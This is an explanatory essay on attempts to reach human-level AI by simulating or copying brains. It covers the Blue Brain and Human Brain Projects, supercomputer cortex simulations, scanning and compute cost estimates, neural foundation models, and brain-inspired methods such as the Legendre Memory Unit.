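Markram had founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate a small piece of rat cortex in detail, using a supercomputer that IBM contributed. Ten years later, in October 2015, Scientific American's article criticized him for still not having published a comprehensive paper on the results. One appeared that same month. It described a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, with up to 13 types of ion channel per cell.

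By then Markram had won support for a much larger project, the Human Brain Project. In January 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two showcase research projects, each of which was to receive about a billion euros over ten years. The Commission wanted research that would help European industry catch up in computing. Many neuroscientists thought the project's goal was unrealistic. A common objection was that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about the software running on it.

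Scientists revolted in 2014 after the project's three-member executive committee, which included Markram, cut much of its research on cognition. Eighteen laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed an open letter of protest in July, and the total later passed 800. A mediation committee of 27 scientists reviewed the dispute and, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point. It found that Markram and two others controlled how the project distributed money, including funding for their own work, and that Markram sat on all the advisory boards while also reporting to them.

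In February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the executive committee. A 22-member board replaced the committee, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*. Markram lost the leadership, and the project shifted towards databases, software and medical applications. Markram said in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

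The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It had received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project's own report, counts 155 institutions and more than 3,000 publications. Researchers produced an atlas with three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain areas and found six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. They also mapped a part of the hippocampus with about five million neurons and 40 billion synapses. In a trial with 356 people at 11 French hospitals, doctors tested whether a model built from a patient's own brain scans could help locate the source of epileptic seizures before surgery. EBRAINS, an online platform, makes the project's data and simulation tools available to other scientists.

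This is useful science, but it isn't what Markram had promised. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

This counts less against detailed simulation than it might seem. The project largely gave up its original goal after two years and received only part of the money, so its failure may partly reflect bad management. But there was also a scientific problem. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, points out that the tools to measure many of the subcellular details did not exist, and that the project never intended to build them. This makes the comparison with weather forecasting a poor one. Forecasters know the laws that govern air and water, and they start each run from a huge number of fresh measurements, while Markram's team had good equations for neurons but very few of the values to put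 into them.

### Four million detailed neurons

Blue Brain's modellers continued working on rat cortex. Their largest model of it has 4.2 million neurons and covers eight areas that process touch and other bodily sensations. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and Courcol, 2026) describes how the neurons are placed and connected, and gives a total of 14.2 billion synapses. The companion paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, reports the results of the team's simulations.

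In their published assessment, eLife's reviewers found the results solid but thought the team could probably have obtained them with "a much smaller portion of the model". One reviewer noted that only one figure showed a simulation of all eight areas, while most of the others used one or a few small columns of cortex, much as in 2015. No simulation represented an animal doing a task or feeling something realistic. The team also compared the model mostly with recordings of rats' responses to whisker touches, even though the model leaves out the area that specialises in whiskers.

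The modellers replied that they had to get the columns right before they could trust anything larger, and that they hadn't known whether the full model would settle into stable activity. They also wanted to publish a resource for others, and other studies have since used it to investigate EEG signals and how activity spreads between areas. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a scientific instrument, but it doesn't support the idea that function emerges once a detailed model is large enough, because the team hardly used the extra size.

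One result shows what detail can contribute. Electrodes in living brains tend to overestimate how often neurons fire because they miss the ones that rarely do. The simulated cortex responded realistically to stimuli when its neurons fired spontaneously at 10 to 50 percent of the recorded rates, and the middle of that range agrees with an earlier estimate of the bias. The reviewer was less impressed, because some comparisons looked better at higher rates, where the network tended to burst into synchronised activity resembling epilepsy. Still, the result is a claim about real brains that experimenters can test, and it came from a model that nobody had designed to perform a function.

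### Whole cortices on supercomputers

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulations of this kind. In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons, each divided into several hundred compartments. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a network with as many neurons as a human brain, which ran on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine.

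| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Speed | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of 32 macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 15 times slower than real time | Resting activity under light anaesthesia |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9–10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 times slower | Resting activity |
| Human cortex on JUPITER, projected | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | – | – |
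| Human brain on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not reported | Resting and epilepsy-like activity |

None of these simulations produced behaviour. They had no task to perform and no body to perform it with.

The mouse simulation is the closest to what Markram had in mind, and it runs unusually fast. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire, a technology news site, that even much smaller detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thinks a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, would fit on the same computer. But the model has no plasticity and no neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov stressed that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, was more confident in detailed models. He said in the Allen Institute's announcement,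 "God is in the details, so in the biophysically detailed models, I believe."

The two largest machines in the table show how much more computing power biological detail requires. Fugaku's team used 145,728 nodes to simulate about 62 neurons per node. LineShine simulates 4.7 million per node. Its nodes are roughly 40 times as powerful, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Feng and colleagues reached human scale by using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, so their simulation is relevant to Markram's debate mainly because of its size. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly the blocks connect. Inside a block of cortex, about 870,000 neurons follow a standard circuit, with randomly drawn connections. They left out plasticity because too little is known to set its parameters across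 a whole brain. Since the synapses never change, the program can regenerate a neuron's connections from a random seed each time that neuron fires instead of storing them. On a small part of the brain, the team's compression methods together cut memory use by 78 percent. They also plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons to compare normal and epileptic activity, and the epileptic network fired in more irregular clusters.

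The JUPITER figures are a projection. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, tested their method on up to 1,024 graphics processors, with a randomly connected network that reached about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. They then used these tests to estimate how large a network the German supercomputer could hold. Markus Diesmann, a member of the team, told New Scientist that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones, as Futurism reports. That may be true, but the clearest evidence that size brings new abilities comes from trained artificial networks, and nobody has trained these simulations to do anything.

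Some researchers now want to collect the missing data first. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on recordings that scientists plan to make over five years. This approach is quite different from assembling a brain out of accurate parts, and the article reports doubts about whether the project is useful or feasible.

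### How much detail does behaviour need?

Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo reply to Markram that modellers should tie large brain models closely to behaviour and use methods that allow the level of detail to vary. Eliasmith and Trujillo are wary of anyone who insists on one correct level of detail and expects interesting behaviour to appear by itself.

If a model performs a task, its builders can add or remove a biological detail and see whether performance changes. This is a strong answer to the argument for including every detail, because no simulation does. The Fugaku simulation has hundreds of compartments per neuron but no dopamine. Its builders also had to choose what to leave out, and without any behaviour to measure, they can't easily tell whether they chose well.

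BioSpaun, built by Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Choo, was an experiment of this kind. They replaced the simple neurons in selected parts of Spaun with a model of a pyramidal neuron that has 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel, similar in complexity to Blue Brain's. In a small test circuit, the detailed neurons transmitted a signal with about twice the error of the simple ones. But with detailed neurons in the last stage of its visual system, Spaun still recognised 94 percent of handwritten digits, the same as before. Using them in the part of the frontal cortex that stores the current task made no observable difference either.

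The team then simulated tetrodotoxin, the puffer fish poison, which blocks sodium channels. Spaun's simple neurons have no sodium channels. In the visual area, accuracy hardly fell even with half the channels blocked, though it dropped to chance at 72 percent. In the frontal area, blocking only about 20 percent seriously impaired performance. BioSpaun began to count but lost track of the task, and on counts of five it usually gave no answer within the two-second limit. When repeating a list, it started correctly, but its accuracy was at chance after two items.

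The difference probably arises because small errors build up in the frontal area, which serves as a memory, whereas signals pass through the visual area only once. BioSpaun thus links two different failures of behaviour to the same molecular change. No one has checked these predictions against animals given the drug, and the team calls the work preliminary.

The experiment shows that detail is largely unnecessary for Spaun's tasks, but it was not a fair test of what branches can do. The modellers spread the excitatory synapses evenly along one part of the dendrite and strengthened the distant ones, so that each incoming spike had roughly the same effect on the cell body. This made the branched neurons act much like points. The two-branch neuron described above gets its extra ability from having particular inputs on particular branches, and BioSpaun never used that arrangement.

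Other researchers have tried to measure how much a single neuron can do. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed thousands of random input patterns into a detailed model of a rat neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict its output. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, they measured the neuron's complexity by the size of the network needed, which was five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the complexity came from the way these receptors let inputs on the same branch reinforce each other.

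Human neurons appear to be more complex still. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compares a human cell with a rat cell from the same layers of cortex by testing how well artificial networks with 128 units per layer predict each one. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately, because its dendrites are larger and more branched and its NMDA receptors respond more steeply. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), which announced the full study by Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues, suggests that future AI could use similarly powerful units.

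These studies measured simulated neurons that received artificial input, so they show what a neuron's equations allow but not how much of that capacity real neurons use. If real neurons use most of it, simple models leave out a great deal, and an emulation would need far more computing power than a neuron count suggests. But the results also weaken Markram's argument, because artificial networks of about a thousand very simple units reproduced the neuron's output well without any ion channels. A modeller who cares only about a neuron's output could therefore replace the neuron with a small network.

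*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) compares point neurons and branched neurons that use equal resources. Eight point neurons with eight inputs each have 64 connections. Four neurons with four branches each and four inputs per branch also have 64, but this layer has half as many outputs to send. That would be an advantage in large simulations, since Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between computers as the main bottleneck for networks of point neurons.

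## The case for copying an existing brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then researchers at Oxford University, examined the idea of copying a working brain. This differs from assembling one out of functions, as Spaun's builders did, or out of cells, as Markram's team tried to do.

The argument for copying a brain is that human intelligence comes from the brain's workings. A computer that copied those workings faithfully enough would therefore have human-level intelligence too, even if nobody understood how the brain thinks.

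A technician can move an old accounting program to a new machine without reading its code, as long as every bit arrives intact and the new machine carries out each instruction as the old one did. Copying a brain would likewise avoid the need to analyse each ability before building it, a need that limits Spaun.

### What has to be true

The argument rests on four premises, and the first two underlie any attempt to reach human-level AI by simulating a brain.

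- Physicalism. Everything a person does has physical causes in the brain and body.
- Computability. A computer can reproduce those causes, at least closely enough to get equivalent behaviour.
- A separable level of detail. Somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain, there is a level at which a model can ignore everything finer. If that level is the neuron, the program needs to know how each neuron responds but not what its proteins are doing.
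- Feasible scanning. Someone can measure a brain at that level, for a price that somebody will pay.

Physicalism is the least problematic assumption, because the argument needs only a weak form of it. A philosopher who thinks consciousness is non-physical can still accept the conclusion, provided consciousness doesn't affect how neurons behave.

The claim that a computer can reproduce what a brain does is less controversial than the claim that a brain is a computer. The neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debate the second claim in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), and the neuroscientist Romain Brette discusses it in *The Brain Is Not A Machine*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Converging Dialogues. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Astronomers can calculate where Mars will be next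 year, though the Solar System isn't a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks no computer can reproduce the quantum effects in neurons, but few neuroscientists agree.

A related worry is that tiny errors in a simulation grow until it no longer matches the original. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, Sandberg and Bostrom's answer is to tolerate errors smaller than the brain's own noise. The same brain never responds in exactly the same way twice, so a copy is good enough if its responses differ from the original's by no more than the original's own responses vary. Even that standard is probably too strict for human-level AI, because the copy only needs to give sensible answers, even if the original would have answered differently.

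The most doubtful premise is that the brain has a separable level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's own estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on the level. The top of that range is a thousand trillion times the bottom, mostly because nobody knew which level was right.

There is decent evidence that a brain simulation can work at some level above atoms. People go on thinking through a fever, a glass of wine and the steady loss of brain cells, so thought can't depend on the exact state of every molecule. But an anaesthetic that acts on a few kinds of receptor can stop thought completely. A model without those receptors might still work well, but its builders couldn't assume that the missing details were unimportant.

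### Structure and rules

To copy a brain, researchers need its structure (which neurons connect to which, and how strongly) and the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs. In the software example, the structure corresponds to the bits of the program and the rules to what the processor does with them.

To get the structure, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which are mostly splitting one neuron into pieces or merging two into one. The process destroys the brain, so technicians can't return to it later for a measurement they missed.

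Electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry. They don't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in a membrane. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, can show some of this. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells the tissue up to about 20 times in each direction. This makes synapses big enough to see with an ordinary light microscope, and fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins. One team labelled more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain.

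The rules for how neurons respond are harder to get, because a dead neuron doesn't respond to anything. Shape offers some clues. In 2021 Holler and colleagues made electrical measurements of connections in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same connections under an electron microscope, and found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues want to extend this approach by collecting wiring, proteins and activity from the same small animals, learning how structure determines function, and applying the result to mammals.

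If this works, its big advantage is that researchers would mostly have to work out the rules only once, whereas every new brain needs a new scan. This is because neurons of the same type probably follow much the same rules. But rules learned from a fish may not hold for human neurons, which have much larger dendrites, and Schons calls the approach speculative. The rules also have to cover how synapses change with experience, which researchers understand much less well than how synapses transmit a spike.

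### What the 2025 survey found

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping connections and running simulations. Recording has improved about a hundredfold, taking into account both the number of neurons and how often instruments sample them. Electrodes now pick up several thousand neurons at once instead of a few hundred. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex.

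That is still far from a whole brain. The most complete recording of any animal's brain with single-neuron resolution captured about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's neurons at once. Calcium signals are also usually too slow to show individual spikes. The mouse has to keep its head still, and in mice that move freely, the best systems follow only about a thousand neurons.

Human recordings are far smaller. In one study, surgeons inserted high-density probes into the brains of eight patients during operations and recorded 596 neurons, at most about 100 at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. Schons estimates that a complete recording of a human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second, from 86 billion neurons sampled 200 times each. The best optical systems manage about 20 million a second. Better cameras won't make up the difference, because light scatters so much in brain tissue that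 these systems can't resolve single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep.

Mapping has better prospects, because researchers can image dead tissue for as long as they need. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail for mapping is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and experts had checked 104 of them in the first release.

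Simulations have also become much larger, but Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that they "remain severely data-constrained". Modellers rarely have wiring and activity from the same animal. Even when they do, a model can produce the same activity with many different settings, so researchers would have to switch individual neurons on and off in living animals to find the right ones. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus has spent more than $10 million since 2019 on a dataset from a single zebrafish larva. The team recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it was alive, then scanned its brain.

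The worm is the best evidence that brain emulation is limited by a lack of data. Schons notes that a single 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, enough for six worms, so computing power can't be why nobody has emulated even one.

### The computing a human brain would need

A rough calculation shows where the work comes from. Simulators usually update everything every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. For the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, that makes $1.64\times10^{18}$ updates a second. If each takes about six arithmetic operations, the total is

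$$1.64\times10^{14}\times10^{4}\times6\approx10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure for a human brain, about 10 exaflops.

The neurons add little to the total computation. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs at most about 40 operations per simulated millisecond. For a neuron with five compartments, each with its own ion currents, a reasonable estimate is 5,000. Multiplying these figures by 86 billion neurons gives the first row below.

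| Operations per second | Simple neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | $3\times10^{15}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ |
| All synapses, updated 10,000 times a second | $10^{19}$ | $10^{19}$ |
| All synapses, updated only when a spike arrives | $10^{15}$ | $10^{15}$ |

The last row assumes one spike per neuron per second, within the usual resting range for human cortex. Most synapses are idle most of the time, so a program that skips idle synapses does 10,000 times less work on synapses. The total then falls from $10^{19}$ to about $4\times10^{15}$ with simple neurons, or $4\times10^{17}$ with detailed ones. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because tracking trillions of separate events also takes computation.

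Memory use is harder to reduce. Storing one 32-bit number for each of the 164 trillion synapses takes 0.66 petabytes, and storing four per synapse takes 2.6. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate one to three petabytes. The largest graphics processors they considered hold 288 gigabytes, so three petabytes would fill more than 10,000 of them. Schons estimates that a simulation using the simplest kind of neuron would need 20,000 processors, and these would still spend much of their time waiting for data. The LineShine simulation of 86 billion neurons saved memory by regenerating its random connections whenever it needed them. An emulation would have to store its connections, because they would be measurements of a particular brain.

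Even so, a cluster of 20,000 processors is clearly feasible, since the AI company xAI had already put 100,000 into one by 2024. There will be enough computing power if a few compartments per neuron is the right level of detail, but these estimates are useless if an emulation has to track individual molecules. The estimates also leave out glia, neuromodulators and long-term plasticity, so the emulation they describe could not form new lasting memories.

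### What the scan would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume. At the same speed and price, imaging it would take 240,000 microscope-years and cost $480–720 billion.

Expansion microscopy is slower today but uses cheaper instruments. The most detailed demonstration that Zanichelli and colleagues describe covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, a rate of 1.35 cubic millimetres a year for one microscope running continuously. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The table below assumes that each microscope costs $200,000, a typical price for a fast light-based system, and that the project buys enough of them to finish in a year.

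| Method | Microscope-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, at the 2023 rate for a mouse | 240,000 | $480–720 billion for imaging |
| Expansion microscopy, at the demonstrated speed | 890,000 | $180 billion for microscopes |
| Expansion microscopy, if it were 50 times faster | 18,000 | $4 billion for microscopes |

Some light microscopes already scan far faster at coarser resolution, so the last row is ambitious but not absurd. However, it leaves out staff, chemicals and storage, and labelling more proteins means imaging the tissue several times. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (billions of terabytes). Compression by a factor of 128, which one team achieved without harming the reconstruction, would reduce that to about 20 exabytes.

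Checking the reconstruction could cost even more. Experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron on the cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80, but checking would still take nearly two million people a year of full-time work. Most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum and should be faster to check, but a human connectome depends on automating this step almost completely. Schons and many of the experts Schons consulted expect that to happen soon.

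Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, assuming automated checking and today's equipment prices. The estimate multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, roughly the ratio of neurons in the two brains. Scaling imaging costs by brain volume instead would more than double the figure. Yet Schons also expects the first complete human emulation to cost only tens of billions, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten. The two estimates are consistent only if scanning becomes much cheaper first.

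Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. This matters for the original argument, which depends on copying a brain that is already intelligent. Combining data about how types of neurons respond should do no harm, but combining several people's wiring might, because much of what a person knows is presumably stored in connections unique to them.

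### Training a network on brain activity

Researchers can record a brain's activity and train an artificial neural network to predict it, without scanning the brain's wiring. If the predictions become accurate enough, the network might serve as a copy of the brain's function, even if its internal workings differ from the brain's.

The best example so far is a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025. The team, which included Andreas Tolias of Stanford University, recorded brain activity while mice watched films. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes the films as mostly action movies. The data included 900 minutes of recordings and about 67,000 neurons.

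The model has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's pupil to work out what image reaches its eye. Another tracks the animal's behaviour, such as how fast it is running, because that changes how visual neurons respond. A large shared core turns this information into a list of features, $\mathbf{h}(t)$, that changes from moment to moment. A readout then predicts the activity of each neuron. In simplified form,

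$$\hat{r}_i(t) = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}(t)$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is the predicted activity of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a set of weights that says how much that neuron depends on each feature. Training adjusts all the parts to bring the predictions closer to the recordings.

The core makes this a foundation model, meaning a large network that is trained once on broad data and then adapted to particular cases. Wang and colleagues trained the core on data from eight mice. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and refitted only the other parts. The resulting model predicted the activity of the new mouse's neurons better than a model trained from scratch on that mouse alone, so the core had evidently learned something that mouse visual systems have in common.

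The model also predicted responses to films outside its training set, so it had done more than memorise the training films. In the team's tests, the simulated neurons responded most strongly to the same angles and positions as the real ones. But the researchers write, in a passage The Debrief quotes, that the model covers only parts of the mouse visual system "under passive viewing conditions".

Several groups are now attempting something similar for people. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced the March 2026 release of a model that predicts how human brains respond to complex stimuli. Researchers on the five-year Stanford Digital Brain Project plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, The Transmitter reports. They will use fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which picks up the faint magnetic fields of active neurons. Private donors are paying for the project,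 and Stanford hasn't said how much. Other groups, including the brain-implant maker Neuralink, are building or releasing such models for humans or mice.

All these projects rest on the assumption that brain models, like language models, will keep making better predictions as their training data grows. That assumption is reasonable for prediction, but neither of Stanford's methods can resolve single neurons, so a model trained on Stanford's data would copy the activity of large groups of cells.

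### Prediction, explanation and the body

In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault discussed these models in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they disagreed over whether a model that predicts brain activity well also explains anything about the brain, and whether scientists can understand a brain without modelling its body.

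A foundation model may not explain the brain, because it has so many parameters that looking inside it may be no more enlightening than looking inside a brain. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts this with Newton's laws, which can explain to a child why someone on a swivel chair spins faster after pulling in their arms and legs. Nobody knows whether these models contain anything so compact. A defender can reply that experimenters can at least run millions of tests on a model and look for patterns, which they can't do on an animal. Jain and Lichtman (2026) go further and suggest that AI will help create a new definition of "understanding" the brain, based on function.

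Copying a brain is attractive because it could produce human-level AI without an explanation of how the brain works. The lack of an explanation is therefore not an objection for someone who wants only human-level AI.

The body matters more. Brunton made the case for it in a January essay in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). Brains evolved together with bodies, and a brain can sense and act on the world only through a body. The mechanics of limbs and muscles also help control movement, so the nervous system's role in control is hard to understand without them. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* adds that how an animal moves determines what information it gathers next. Brunton and colleagues are working on a fruit fly model that joins the nervous system to a simulated body.

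Brunton also points out that the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is weak evidence that intelligence needs a body, since those systems all have blood too, and that doesn't show that intelligence needs blood. The argument about movement is much stronger, because a simulated brain that can't affect what it senses next can't look around, experiment or correct a mistake.

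It is less clear how good the body has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments on both sides. Motor skills depend on the exact length and weight of a person's limbs, and hormones from the rest of the body constantly affect mood and drive. But people who lose limbs or hear through cochlear implants remain the same people with the same memories, so a rough substitute may be enough. However, people adapt to an implant by learning, and an emulation with frozen weights couldn't adapt to an unfamiliar body in the same way.

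### Abilities, or only responses?

A model that predicts a brain's activity almost perfectly in every recorded situation still might not be able to do what the brain can do.

For example, suppose a neuron's activity is $10s + 8m$, where $s$ is the strength of a visual stimulus and $m$ is how fast the mouse is running. If the mouse happens to run faster when the stimulus is stronger, so that $m = s$ in every recording, the correct model fits the data perfectly, but so do $18s$, which ignores running, and $18m$, which ignores vision. More recordings of the same kind would never show which model is right, even though the three predict different activity (10, 18 and 0) when a mouse that is standing still sees a stimulus of strength 1.

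The remedy is to find situations where good models disagree and run the experiment there. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University discusses this strategy in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). It should work well for vision, where experimenters can make any image they like, but it would be much harder for human thought, because nobody can list the situations in which a person might have to think.

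The recordings also contain too little data to determine a person's wiring. Stanford's plan comes to about 140 hours of recording per person. If a scanner measured 100,000 small blocks of brain once a second, that would give 50 billion numbers, or about one for every 3,000 synapses in the neocortex, and many of those numbers would nearly repeat one another. At best, a model could learn some other mechanism that produces similar activity.

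A model that learned to predict brain activity might pick up some of the brain's abilities. By learning to predict text, language models have picked up many of the abilities people used to write it, even though text reveals far less about a brain than a scanner does.

The enormous amount of text available contains the results of thinking, such as proofs, plans and arguments, whereas a brain recording of someone watching a film contains very little problem-solving. The mouse model doesn't even generate eye movements, since it takes the position of the pupil from the real mouse. To capture people's abilities in a model, researchers would have to record people doing many kinds of difficult work and train the model to predict their actions as well as their brain activity. Most models so far cover one brain region, or a few related ones, during fairly similar tasks.

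Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, value the human brain as a model for AI partly because people cope well with conditions far from anything they have experienced. To test whether a brain model had copied an ability, researchers could train it on recordings of people doing some tasks, connect it to a simulated body or at least a keyboard, and give it a task that was missing from the recordings. It would pass if it performed the task about as well as the people could. The mouse model has passed only a much easier test, predicting how neurons respond to new images.

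## The case for borrowing the brain's principles instead of simulating it

Much of the field known as NeuroAI rests on the view that AI should borrow ideas from the brain without trying to replicate it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, made the case with three co-authors in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They want to know which computations brains perform and by what algorithms, and care much less about how cells carry these out. They contrast this approach with the Blue Brain Project's. An engineer can use any method that works, even if no brain could use it. Hassabis and his co-authors also argue that if engineers invent a technique and neuroscientists then find something like it in the brain, the technique is probably worth pursuing.

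In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test" as a goal for the field. Turing's original test requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation, while this one requires an artificial animal to deal with its surroundings as skilfully as the living one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Zador and colleagues chose such skills because all animals share them after more than 500 million years of evolution, and they expect machines with these skills to lead to the next generation of AI.

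So far AI has advanced in a different order, and it can now prove theorems but can't do what a beaver does. The embodied test is still a good measure of what robots lack, but AI evidently doesn't need to pass it to do abstract work. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) adds a stricter requirement for models of the brain, that their internal activity should match a brain's about as closely as one individual's brain matches another's.

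Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason for not copying brains in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He estimates that about 96 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts out with no useful knowledge and learns everything within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies inborn drives and reflexes. If he is right, an adult's wiring is mostly a product of learning, much as the billions of weights in a language model are the product of a fairly short training program. Researchers who discovered the brain's learning algorithm could run it without scanning anyone's brain, and Byrnes expects this to happen before anybody emulates a human brain.

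The main question is how much evolution built into the brain. Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour is innate, which would make a learning algorithm alone far less useful. Byrnes can reply that many innate behaviours come from the brainstem, and that the genome is much too small to specify every connection in a human cortex. But the genome could still specify the cortex's general layout, which might greatly affect what the algorithm can learn.

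### How the Legendre Memory Unit works

One idea from Spaun's laboratory has entered mainstream AI, and published papers document each step. A network that processes speech or sensor readings needs a record of the past few seconds of input. Storing every value takes a lot of memory, especially when the sensor takes readings often. *Legendre Memory Units* (Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith, 2019) describes a component, the LMU, that compresses a sliding window of input into a few numbers.

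The LMU grew out of a spiking model called the Delay Network. Synaptic currents fade within a fraction of a second, yet animals can respond to events from several seconds earlier. The modellers therefore looked for connections that would let a group of neurons reproduce its input after a delay. Neurons in the resulting network behave in some ways like "time cells", which are found in the hippocampus and elsewhere and fire at particular moments after an event.

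The compression works by describing the recent past as a sum of standard curves. The first is a constant, the second a straight line, the third a parabola, and so on. These are the Legendre polynomials, $P_i$, and the memory stores how much of each one the window contains. If the window is $\theta$ seconds long and the memory holds $d$ numbers, $m_0$ to $m_{d-1}$, the input $u$ from $\theta'$ seconds ago is approximately

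$$u(t-\theta') \approx \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} P_i\!\left(\frac{\theta'}{\theta}\right) m_i(t)$$

As time passes, the memory has to update these numbers without looking back at the original input. It follows the equation

$$\theta\,\frac{d\mathbf{m}}{dt} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{B}u$$

The entries of the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and the vector $\mathbf{B}$ are fixed:

$$a_{ij} = (2i+1)\begin{cases}-1 & i<j\\ (-1)^{i-j+1} & i\ge j\end{cases}\qquad b_i = (2i+1)(-1)^i$$

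With only two numbers in the memory, this becomes

$$\theta\,\frac{dm_0}{dt} = u - m_0 - m_1, \qquad \theta\,\frac{dm_1}{dt} = 3\,(m_0 - m_1 - u)$$

Here $m_0$ is the signal's average over the window and $m_1$ measures the signal's slope. $P_0$ is always 1, while $P_1$ rises from −1 at the present moment to 1 at the far end of the window.

Suppose the window is one second long and the input has been rising by 1 per second and is now 10. The average is then 9.5, and $m_1$ is −0.5. Reading the memory gives 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 for the present, 9.5 for half a second ago and 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 for a full second ago, all correct. The equations also keep the memory up to date, since the average grows at 10 − 9.5 + 0.5 = 1 per second and the slope stays the same because 9.5 + 0.5 − 10 is zero.

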